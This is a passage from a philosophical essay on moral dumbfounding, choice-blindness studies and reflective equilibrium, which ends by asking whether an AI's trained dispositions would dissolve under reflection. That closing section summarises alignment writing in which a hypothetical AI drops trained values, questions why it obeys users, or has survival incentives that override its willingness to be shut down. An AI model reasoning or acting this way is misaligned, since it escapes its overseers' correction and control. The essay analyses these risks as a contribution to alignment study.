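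Here a judgment did change, and people acted on the new one. But the topic was favourable. Schwitzgebel told UC Riverside that the researchers chose meat partly because opinion about it varies widely and people are more likely to change their minds about it than about other topics. The lessons also gave students reasons to adopt a new judgment, whereas a dumbfounding interview mostly takes away reasons for an old one. The change is also hard to attribute to the argument alone, because the students talked with their classmates and many of them saw a video. Haidt could describe much of this as social persuasion. The researchers did not select students who had no reasons for their earlier views, so the studies cannot show what happens to dumbfounded people.

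Changes over weeks or months are also hard to interpret without knowing how much judgments drift on their own. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that stability is often considered a hallmark of moral judgment, although few researchers had tested it. The 2020 meat study avoids this problem by comparing two groups after the lesson.

Professional ethicists have spent far longer on such questions. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethicists said eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed less in what they ate. Years of argument may have changed the ethicists' judgments more than their habits, but people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists.

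Long training does not stop irrelevant factors from influencing judgments about particular cases either. People rate a trolley case differently depending on which other case they have just read. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers for such order effects in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). The philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case did not reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion on it.

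These philosophers knew the arguments about trolley cases better than almost anyone, and many had a principle ready to apply. But in an earlier study, published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some had apparently fitted their principle to the judgments they had just made, even though they would have judged the same cases differently in a different order.

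## What happens when people examine values they have never had to defend

Almost everyone agrees that honesty, equality and loyalty matter, but few people ever have to say why. These values are more general than a verdict on Julie and Mark. They bear on many different acts, and people often cite them as reasons for their verdicts. As Bardi and Goodwin explain in their work on value change, psychologists have mostly expected values to be harder to change than attitudes, which are opinions about particular things, because they see values as central to a person's sense of self.

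### Values as truisms

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are cultural truisms, beliefs that many people share and hardly anyone questions. The psychologist William McGuire had studied truisms in the early 1960s, using examples such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because nobody attacks such a belief, people don't collect arguments for it. Maio and Olson suspected that people's values might be just as poorly supported.

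To test whether people had already worked out reasons for their values, Maio and Olson looked at whether searching for reasons changed how people rated a value. Simply asking for reasons would not have tested this, since most people can come up with something. Suppose a woman rates honesty as extremely important and then spends a few minutes writing down why. If she worked out her reasons long ago, she will recall them, and they will support her rating. If she never did, she has to think of some on the spot, and these may make honesty seem either more or less important than she had said. The hypothesis that people lack ready reasons therefore predicts that ratings will change, but doesn't predict the direction.

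In the first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. An alternative explanation is that thinking hard about anything may change how a person rates it. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants reasons supporting the values, and analysing reasons changed the ratings only of people who had not received any. This result is more convincing, although the supplied reasons may have steadied ratings partly because participants could infer from them what the experimenters thought of the values.

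In the third experiment, the effect appeared in people who differed in a range of personal characteristics. After people analysed their reasons, their ratings predicted their attitudes on related matters less well than their earlier ratings had, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust what they say and do to suit their company. Perhaps these people chose reasons that sounded respectable and then rated the value to match.

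However, someone who lowers their rating of honesty by a point still thinks honesty matters. Looking for reasons can also strengthen a value's influence on behaviour, as Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) found in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*. In a standard laboratory task, participants divided points between groups that had little meaning. They behaved in a more egalitarian way after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an unusual one or merely being reminded of the value. In one of the four experiments, participants came up with reasons for valuing equality in the example. It may be easier to find good reasons for equality in a familiar case than in the abstract.

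### Practice in defending a value

If people have few arguments for their values, a persuasive attack should be able to change their minds, and preparing a defence should help them resist. McGuire compared this preparation to a vaccine. *Inoculation Theory*, a later summary of this research, describes two parts of the preparation, which are warning people that somebody is about to challenge their belief and refuting the challenge in advance.

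In the first experiment in *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), some participants prepared a defence of equality before they read a message attacking it. They either thought of arguments for equality or answered arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded by the message than people who had prepared nothing.

This result differs from that of the dumbfounding interviews, where few people changed their verdict. Bernard and colleagues' message argued against the value itself, which Haidt's interviewer hardly did, and people with no defence ready were easier to persuade. The experiment also suggests that a reason can help people keep a value even if it had no part in forming it. The participants presumably valued equality long before the experiment, and the arguments they thought of during it still protected that value. AI developers are trying something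 comparable when they train models on the reasons for a rule as well as on the rule. But an argument can protect a value without being a good argument, and practice in defending a harmful value might protect it equally well.

### Answers reversed without people noticing

An openly hostile message gives people a chance to argue back. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to secretly change the position people were defending. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, for example that an act can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The rest rated statements on current controversies, such as whether to forbid governments from monitoring e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

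Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements that meant the opposite, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. To make sure they understood, the experimenter first restated each position as a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that".

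Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the speakers' original answers then judged the transcribed explanations. They agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

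People corrected reversals of their ratings more often when the original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as generally strong were no better at noticing reversals.

This effect is called choice blindness, and it depends partly on trust in the researcher. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues asked 77 students to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice, sometimes while looking at the face they had rejected. Halfway through, some students saw a fake error message, which an actor posing as a researcher fixed either confidently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the inept researcher noticed, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent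 one and 13% of those who had seen no error. The difference had faded by the last swap. The study used faces, but people who see their own mark beside a moral statement have a similar reason to trust the form. Royzman's students had likewise deferred to an interviewer who told them there was no harm.

Choice blindness fits Haidt's view that people readily construct arguments for a position after the fact, but it also poses a problem for intuitionists. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had moral gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports an attempt to reconcile choice blindness with intuitionism. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong and later reread some of the descriptions with the opposite answer attached. Half saw the answer while they read, and half saw it only after they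 finished. The researchers expected the second group to reject more of the false answers, because they would have felt their own intuition first, but the groups did not differ.

Some evidence suggests that people sense a swap they do not report. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered answers to an online political survey in Argentina and asked people how confident they were in each answer on the screen. Confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people did not correct, and 80 for their real answers at a similar level of agreement. This small difference suggests that the altered answers did not feel entirely like their own.

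People in both kinds of experiment defend the view they think is theirs. In a dumbfounding interview, they are right about which view that is, so they seem firm in it. When a researcher has switched their answers, the same tendency can lead them to defend the opposite view.

### How long the reversals last

The people in the park learned about the trick at the end of the session, so nobody could tell whether their new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing the trick. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The software then moved two of their marks to the opposite side of the scale. Participants reviewed these and two unaltered answers with the experimenter.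 Half only confirmed each answer, while the others also explained it. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

People accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how often their later rating was on the opposite side of the midline from their original rating, with the first experiment's figure listed first.

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
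|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted alterations to answers they had been less sure of. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which statements to alter. By this comparison, the alterations moved opinions within minutes by about 13 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later, the shifts were about 5 and 7 points.

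Strandberg and colleagues also found that, among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it, in both experiments. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the alterations, so the ones they let through may have concerned opinions they cared less about. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. Talking for longer about an accepted answer made no difference to how far people moved.

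In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested whether people must be deceived for their answers to shift. They had 145 students explain answers about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they could be useful. Some explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered, while others knowingly explained similar answers as a hypothetical exercise. A week later, both groups had shifted towards the answers they had explained, with no large difference between them. The shift did not spread to other questions on the same scale. The study did not test moral values, but its results suggest that explaining a position can move people towards it even when they know it was never theirs.

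Deeply held beliefs can shift too. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions about topics such as life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers, and their religious attitudes then shifted more than one standard deviation in that direction. Religious participants noticed the reversals as often as atheists did.

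Results for voting intentions have been less consistent. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to match the views of the opposing political camp. People detected at most 22% of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. But when Rieznik and colleagues told 56 people in Buenos Aires, a week before a presidential election, that their answers put them on the other side, none changed their intended vote. Some said the questions hadn't captured their real political beliefs. Among online participants, 5% of those with altered answers changed their intended vote, barely more than the 3.9% in the control group.

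The Argentine voters missed individual changes about as often as the people in the Swedish park, but they were better at spotting changes to issues central to their own side. Government supporters noticed changes most often on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters on corruption. A person can therefore have many weakly held opinions and still be firm about the few they identify with.

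### Values that people refuse to trade

In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described protected values, which people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. They asked people whether any benefit could be great enough to justify acts such as destroying natural forests. Those who said no also tended to say that the amount of damage did not matter, as though destroying a small forest were as wrong as destroying a large one. Baron and Spranca took this as a sign that protected values are rules against certain acts, because people who were weighing harm should treat more damage as worse.

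The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such commitments sacred values, and found that people may object to someone even considering a trade. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time than of one who decided quickly, even if he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they thought better of him for deliberating. People seem to see putting a price on a child's life as wrong in itself, though they don't object to deliberation as such.

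This attitude could help explain why some values have so few arguments behind them. If merely wondering what a life is worth makes a person look bad, people have a reason not to wonder about it aloud. McHugh and colleagues suggested something similar about incest, which people condemn without discussing.

Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong and not just of taste or custom. Luttrell and Togans (2020) cite this research for the view that opinions based on moral values are especially rigid and influential. In a 2012 experiment by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, people who opposed torture took part in what they believed was a group discussion and learned that most of the others supported it. Those with stronger moral conviction about torture moved less towards the majority. The researchers measured conviction but did not manipulate it, so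 something else about these people could explain part of their resistance.

### How a value can resist pressure and still shift

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments measure different things. Maio and Olson recorded how important people said a value was, whereas Baron and Spranca asked whether they would ever trade it away. For example, a nurse might rate honesty as supremely important. When asked to explain why, she might think of the comforting things she says to frightened patients, realize that honesty has exceptions, and lower her rating a little. If someone offered her money the next day to falsify a record, she would still refuse as firmly as before, because she never considered taking a bribe to be one of those exceptions.

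Whether people keep a value also depends on how it is challenged. The nurse can recognise a bribe as an attack on her honesty, and people who face a hostile majority or an offer of money know that somebody wants them to give way. They can refuse without an argument. When people are asked to explain a value, they have no opponent to refuse. They supply the arguments themselves, and Hall and colleagues observe that participants in their study unwittingly turned their powers of persuasion on themselves while the experimenters stayed neutral.

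Values can weaken under open attack as well as under friendly questions. In Bernard and colleagues' experiment, participants faced an open attack on equality, and the unprepared ones were easier to persuade. Refusal works well against a bribe or a crowd, because neither gives the person a reason to think the value is mistaken, but an argument does, and someone hearing it for the first time may have no answer.

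Protected values can be less absolute than their holders say. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that people's judgments depended partly on their agreement with rules against harm and partly on whether a dilemma drew attention to the rules or to the consequences. In 2000 Baron and Leshner asked people to think of cases in which the benefit might justify an act they had said was never acceptable. Many then stopped claiming that the value had no exceptions, though they could still care about it a great deal.

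## Whether it is reasonable to keep a judgment after its stated reasons fail

People often keep a judgment after losing the argument for it, but this does not show that they should or should not. Someone who still condemns Julie and Mark after running out of reasons may be making a mistake. That depends on whether her judgment was ever based on the reasons she gave, and on whether a judgment can deserve trust without a reason to support it.

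### Derived and basic judgments

Some judgments are derived from other beliefs, and the rest are basic. If Cassie refuses her officemate's tuna only out of concern for dolphins, her refusal is derived from two premises: that one shouldn't eat tuna if catching it endangers dolphins, and that catching this tuna may have done so. Once she accepts Bernie's evidence against the second premise, she can keep her rule about dolphins, but it no longer applies to this can, and nothing else supports her refusal. If she still turns the can down because eating it just doesn't feel right, Royzman and colleagues would call that "ethical fetishism".

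The belief that pain is bad does not depend on the reasons people might give for it. Asked why pain is bad, someone might say that it stops people from working or sleeping. If a doctor then describes a patient whose pain does neither, hardly anyone would conclude that the patient's pain is fine. People believed that pain was bad before they thought of these reasons, so rebutting the reasons removes only whatever extra confidence they had added.

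David Hume made a similar point in 1751. A man may say that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume thought that every such series of explanations has to stop somewhere.

Incest could be like either the tuna case or the pain case. If a listener condemned Julie and Mark only because they might have a child with genetic abnormalities, the contraception should change her mind. But the story mentions the contraception before anyone asks for a verdict, so a listener who was paying attention probably had some other basis for condemning them. She can check by asking herself whether she would approve of the act if she had been certain from the start that no child could result.

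Her judgment may also rest on a reason she has not noticed. Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, points out that people may have inferred a belief about a case from their other moral commitments without realising it. Most people condemn the surgeon who kills a healthy visitor to save five patients as soon as they hear of the case, and Harman thinks they already implicitly believed, or were committed to believing, that such a killing is wrong. If the judgment about Julie and Mark is like this, an interviewer who rebuts her stated reasons has not rebutted her actual reason.

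The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people's deepest values are basic. *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?* quotes him as saying, "Basic values provide reasons, but they are not based on reasons." The same lecture notes object that Prinz overlooks the comparison with the Heinz dilemma. Dumbfounding is evidence that some moral judgments don't follow from principles people know, but it isn't evidence that this is true of all moral judgments. And a value may be basic in someone's psychology without being justified. A racist could hold a prejudice in the same way, so we still need a way to tell which basic judgments to trust.

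### Whether an intuition's origin discredits it

The philosopher Peter Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, thinks we trust our intuitions too much. His argument has four steps:

1. People keep their verdict on Julie and Mark after withdrawing their reasons, so an intuition must have produced it.
2. Many moral intuitions are products of evolution or of a religious upbringing.
3. The features of a case that set off these intuitions often make no moral difference.
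4. We should therefore not use such intuitions to test moral theories or to decide what to do.

Singer illustrates the third step with the trolley cases. Our ancestors could kill someone by pushing or hitting them, but not by throwing a switch, and he thinks this is why pushing a man off a footbridge horrifies us more than diverting a trolley does. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He accepts that facts about evolution cannot by themselves show what is right, so the third step is a moral claim.

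The first step is unwarranted, since people may have reasons that they fail to state. But the argument works without this step. If the second and third steps hold for a particular intuition, we have grounds to discount that intuition whether or not its holder can defend it.

Critics reply that every moral theory, including Singer's utilitarianism, rests on intuitions, so if we reject all intuitions we have no ethics left. Singer answers that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is a "rational intuition". Natural selection favours concern for relatives and allies but not for humanity in general, so he doubts that evolution gave us this judgment. He compares it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's. He admits that it is hard even to say what it means for a moral judgment to have a rational basis.

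This answer removes one ground for doubting the principle without giving a reason to believe it. Harman adds that people probably disagree about general principles as much as about particular cases, so disagreement gives us no reason to prefer the principles. Pain is also a problem for Singer, because evolution surely helped to make us hate it, yet a utilitarian needs the belief that pain is bad. Singer could reply that suffering matters morally, whatever made us care about it. But someone who condemns incest can say the same about the bond between siblings. The two would then be arguing about what matters, and the origins of their intuitions would not settle that argument.

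### Whether repugnance can be wise

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) asks whether anyone can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, of eating human flesh or of murder. He thinks nobody can, but he doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. He concludes that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He treats widespread repugnance as evidence that something is wrong, and expects those who disagree to prove that it is mere timidity or superstition.

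Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. He also thinks reasons can partly express the wisdom in our horror at cloning, and argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity and turn procreation into manufacture. The New Atlantis' *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, which defends a similar view of incest, also concedes that such sentiments are "not always reliable".

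His examples do not all support him equally well. We can say a great deal about why murder is wrong, starting with what the victim loses. Perhaps no argument fully accounts for the horror of it, but having an incomplete reason is very different from having none. The example is therefore of little help in assessing a judgment for which someone can find no reason.

McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, object that Kass gives no way to tell wise repugnance from unwise repugnance. Kass accepts that surgeons are right to overcome their repugnance at cutting into a body. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the behaviour of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating", and many people once felt a similar repugnance at interracial marriage. They presumably trusted their repugnance as much as Kass trusts his.

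Kass could answer that some people's feelings are better trained than others', as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. McConnell and Kennett reply that experts train their intuitions by reflecting on them and correcting them, which makes reasoning the final authority. They discuss the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's fictional student Emily, who becomes restless and sad during a chemistry PhD. She leaves, although she thinks that leaving is irrational, and only later understands that the programme did not suit her. McConnell and Kennett imagine a different ending in which Emily discovers that her restlessness came from gender stereotypes she now rejects. She would have felt the same on the day she left, so although her feeling may have been a response to a good reason, she could not have known this from the feeling alone. They conclude that we should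 stop and think when we feel repugnance, but that the feeling cannot settle the matter.

We can sometimes check an intuition without being able to put it into words. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, proposes that an intuition is good only if the person has learned from cases like the one at hand and received feedback that reflected what they really value. Learning to fish in the Caribbean, for example, may not prepare someone for ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene was replying to Railton's defence of learned intuitions, which compares what Julie and Mark did to playing Russian roulette with their relationship. By Greene's conditions, most people who hear the siblings' story are only partly qualified to judge it. They know a lot about how families fall out, but hardly any have seen what happens to adult siblings who sleep together once and keep it secret. Much of their feedback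 about incest has also come from other people's disapproval, not from seeing its results.

### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

The philosopher John Rawls gave weight to intuitions but held that any of them could be revised. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. We start from considered judgments, the ones we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain, and look for general principles that would explain them. If a principle and a judgment conflict, we can revise either, and we continue until our principles and judgments fit with one another and with everything else we believe. Rawls called even our firmest convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust,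 only "provisional fixed points".

Suppose a woman condemns Julie and Mark but believes that an act is wrong only if it harms somebody. To decide whether to give up the judgment or the principle, she might consider a man who secretly watches his neighbour undress and is never found out. If she condemns him too, and thinks the neighbour was not harmed, she has a second reason to doubt her principle. If she replaced it with a principle about consent, she could explain why the man acted wrongly but not why Julie and Mark did, since they both consented. Her judgment about incest would then be more isolated, and she would have less reason to keep it.

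In reflective equilibrium, a judgment can count as evidence before anyone has found a reason for it. Some philosophers would reject this. Gerald Gaus, for example, approvingly quotes W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian's claim that, insofar as we are rational, we drop a belief when we have tried and failed to find evidence for it. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the method should help us decide what counts as evidence for a moral belief, so we can't apply such a rule at the start.

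Rawls excluded judgments in which people have little confidence, which would favour the typical dumbfounded person, who is very sure. But this can go wrong, as an example in the Stanford entry shows. Someone with far-right convictions may also feel a faint attraction to equality, and discarding his hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to correct his views.

Singer objects that if the method allows only small changes to our starting judgments, it is too conservative and only makes our prejudices more consistent. If it allows us to abandon all of them, it is nearly empty, because the starting judgments hardly constrain the result. He also rejects the comparison with science, in which theories have to fit the data. He argues that scientific theories are meant to explain our observations, while moral theories are meant to guide what we do, so a moral theory could be right even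 if it contradicted all our intuitions.

Knight answers in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Singer does this too when he relies on the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. In the broader version of the method, a person can also weigh Singer's evidence about where intuitions come from. This is a good defence of using judgments in general, but it doesn't show that any particular judgment is reliable. Two careful people who start with different convictions might each reach an equilibrium and still disagree about incest.

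### How much a lost argument proves

A person can also lose an argument while defending a correct view. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), starts with trick proofs that 1 equals 0. Someone who cannot find the mistake in such a proof still knows there is one, because they know that 1 does not equal 0. Fantl thinks the same can be true of arguments about ethics, politics and religion. Failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that an argument is sound if the person would probably have missed one anyway, for instance because the argument uses statistics they never learned.

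The same reasoning applies to failing to find a reason. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that there is a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark. Suppose also that, when questioned by an interviewer, she would fail to state a satisfactory reason 60% of the time if a good one existed and 90% of the time if none did. By Bayes' rule, her failure should lower her confidence to (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 73%. If she instead searched for years, with help from well-informed people on both sides, she might have only a 10% chance of missing a good reason. With the 90% figure unchanged, finding nothing should lower her confidence from 80% to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why failing to find a reason during an hour with a skilled opponent should change her mind much less than failing after a long and thorough search.

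If her judgment is basic, however, she should expect to find no further reason for it, whether or not it is correct, so her failure to find one is not evidence either way. But calling the judgment basic does not make it more credible, and she would still need to ask whether she can trust it.

Fantl accepts what he calls an "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion", that people can dismiss an argument because its conclusion is false, but only if they know that they are right. Feeling certain is not enough. Whether a dumbfounded person *knows* that Julie and Mark did wrong is in dispute. Fantl replies that a feeling that something is obvious can sometimes draw on a lifetime of evidence and so amount to knowledge. He adds that such knowledge is most secure when people understand its basis better than they understand the argument against it.

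That condition helps the dumbfounded person only a little. Haidt's interviewer used no statistics or technical philosophy, and anybody can understand that the siblings used contraception. The listener can still blame the pressure of answering on the spot, but not after she has gone home and thought about it. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing counterarguments.

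### What to do with an unexplained judgment

An ideally careful reasoner might condemn Julie and Mark while believing that nobody came to harm, and have found no reason for her judgment after years of looking. Singer's argument implies that she should drop the judgment if evolution or her upbringing explains it and it doesn't depend on anything that matters morally. Kass would tell her to keep it until somebody shows that it is mere timidity or superstition. Under reflective equilibrium, she would hold it provisionally, with less confidence the worse it fits her other convictions, and give it up if it conflicts with principles that explain more of those convictions.

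Fantl's defence helps her less than it helps an ordinary person in an interview, because it works best for people who could easily have missed a reason, and she has searched so carefully that she probably has not. If she thought there was a reason to find, she should now be much less confident in her judgment. The same search should not make her doubt that pain is bad, because she never expected to find a further reason for that. She therefore has to work out whether her judgment about incest is more like her belief about pain or more like Cassie's refusal of the tuna, and she cannot tell which from her lack of a reason.

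## The argument from human persistence to trained AI dispositions

An AI could be in much the same position as someone who condemns Julie and Mark without being able to say why. Imagine an assistant that never reads private messages in a user's files. Its developers did not write this rule down, and the assistant picked it up in training. One day the messages are the user's own notes to herself, she says it may read them, and they would help with the task. The assistant still doesn't read them, and when it looks for a reason, none of the usual ones applies. According to the dissolution claim, an AI that reflected on this disposition would discard it. But the dumbfounding experiments suggest that it might keep the disposition, as many participants kept judgments they could not justify.

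### Who holds the dissolution claim

The strong form of the dissolution claim is that a reflecting AI *must* discard every disposition for which it finds no reason. None of the writers who come closest to the dissolution claim asserts this form. They expect trained dispositions to be fragile, but mostly for other reasons.

Nate Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, the tendencies that make it act as its developers intend. He imagines developers who train an AI to let certain characters remove it from a video game, hoping that it will later let people shut it down. Once the AI can master fields like physics and bioengineering, its skills carry over to new situations but its willingness to be shut down does not. Soares expects this because many kinds of training teach accurate thinking, which helps with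 almost any goal, while nothing pushes the AI's goals towards the developers' goals as strongly. Almost any goal also gives an AI an incentive to survive, and he expects that incentive to override the trained reflexes.

On this account, a disposition fails when it conflicts with another of the AI's goals, whether or not the AI has a reason for the disposition. The assistant might keep leaving private messages alone as long as this barely interferes with its other goals.

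Soares relies on the persistence of human tastes. People enjoy good meals because eating helped their ancestors reproduce. Many people now know this, yet they feel no temptation to rewire their brains so that they eat only when it serves reproduction. Soares sees this as bad news, because an AI may likewise keep whatever tastes training happened to produce and ignore what its developers were aiming for. But he therefore also expects some dispositions to survive reflection without further justification.

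Soares and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky come closer to the dissolution claim in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they write that any seeds of curiosity or kindness in an AI are "liable to get ripped out" when it reflects. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they add that early progress in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon".

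Their main example is curiosity, which they describe as a rough substitute for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. An AI that can do the calculation may decide that it no longer needs the impulse, unless it has become attached to curiosity for its own sake. This AI knows what its curiosity is for and discards it because it has found a better tool for the same job. The example therefore differs from the dissolution claim, which concerns a disposition that the AI cannot explain.

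Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI will hold its final goals without needing a further reason for them. Suppose an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects, it sees that wanting this leads to more such cheesecakes, which it wants, so they call the goal "self-endorsing". They compare it to people's love for their families and for beautiful sunsets. In their view, an AI will judge its dispositions by its current preferences, including these final goals.

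Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a related worry about values that a model does not understand. In *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces its statement of how Claude should behave, the company writes that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" because they can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. The constitution itself also treats merely imposed values as brittle. Both points are about how well values hold up in new or difficult situations, and neither implies that a model will drop a value when it finds no reason for it. Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, partly because fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

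Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) comes closest to making the full argument. Herd imagines a future assistant, SuperClaude, that keeps track of long tasks by asking what each step is for. After sorting some product reviews, it asks why it did that and remembers that a user wanted to know how good the product was. It might then ask why it follows users' requests at all, and find only "I guess I just do that? Why?"

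Herd does not claim to know what SuperClaude would conclude. It might decide that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its makers intended, or that it can supply its own goals and doesn't need humans for that. Herd thinks harmful conclusions are likely enough to need study, mainly because training leaves an AI's highest goals vague, and many interpretations of those goals would fit its behavior so far.

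Herd builds on Lucassen's *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), which sets out the danger in four steps. First, to do long tasks, an AI must learn to step back from an approach that isn't working. Second, it will probably learn to do this in every domain. Third, it will then step back from "do what the humans tell you" and ask whether that is still worth doing. Fourth, its values will turn out to be conflicting rules of thumb, and resolving the conflicts may change its behaviour drastically. Lucassen is unsure of the argument because all four steps have to hold, and names humans as an intuitive counterexample, at least at human levels of intelligence.

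*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) raises a different worry, that an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain about what values are, and so cannot be sure that it ought to serve human values. That uncertainty would also apply to values the AI has excellent arguments for.

### The argument in its strong form

Although nobody quite defends it, the strong argument is easy to reconstruct from these sources:

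1. The AI has a disposition for which it can find no reason.
2. An agent that reflects on itself asks what each of its dispositions is for.
3. It discards any disposition for which it finds no answer.
4. The AI will therefore discard this disposition.

The second step is plausible for an AI that does long tasks, for the reasons Herd and Lucassen give. Some people also seem to reflect this way. A commenter on *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against* describes highly reflective people who work out what their impulses are steering them towards and then pursue it without waiting for the impulse.

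The third step, discarding any disposition the AI can't explain, is much harder to accept. An agent that applied this policy to everything would ask what its goals are for, then what those further ends are for, until it reached the basic ends where Hume thought explanations have to stop. It would then discard those ends and have no reason to do anything, including reflect. The policy is also a disposition, so if the AI can't say what the policy is for, it would have to discard the policy too.

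An AI that continues to act must therefore keep some dispositions it cannot explain. A more defensible version of the third step is that the AI discards unexplained dispositions it regards as tools and keeps those it values for their own sake. The assistant would then discard its reluctance to read private messages if it saw the reluctance as a means of protecting people, since nobody needs protecting in this case. It would keep the reluctance if it cared about leaving private messages alone in the way that people care about beautiful sunsets, because there would be nothing further to explain.

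Even a tool with no known use may be worth keeping. Someone who finds an old key that fits no lock in the house might leave it in the drawer, because keeping it does no harm and it may open something they have forgotten. An AI that suspects its training gave it useful habits it does not understand could reason the same way. It would be more likely to discard a habit that regularly got in its way, as in the conflicts that Soares and Lucassen describe.

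### The reply from human persistence

The reply based on moral dumbfounding also has several steps:

1. Some people find no reason for one of their moral judgments.
2. They have reflected on the judgment.
3. They keep it.
4. An AI would be similar enough to these people.
5. An AI's unexplained dispositions therefore need not dissolve when it reflects.

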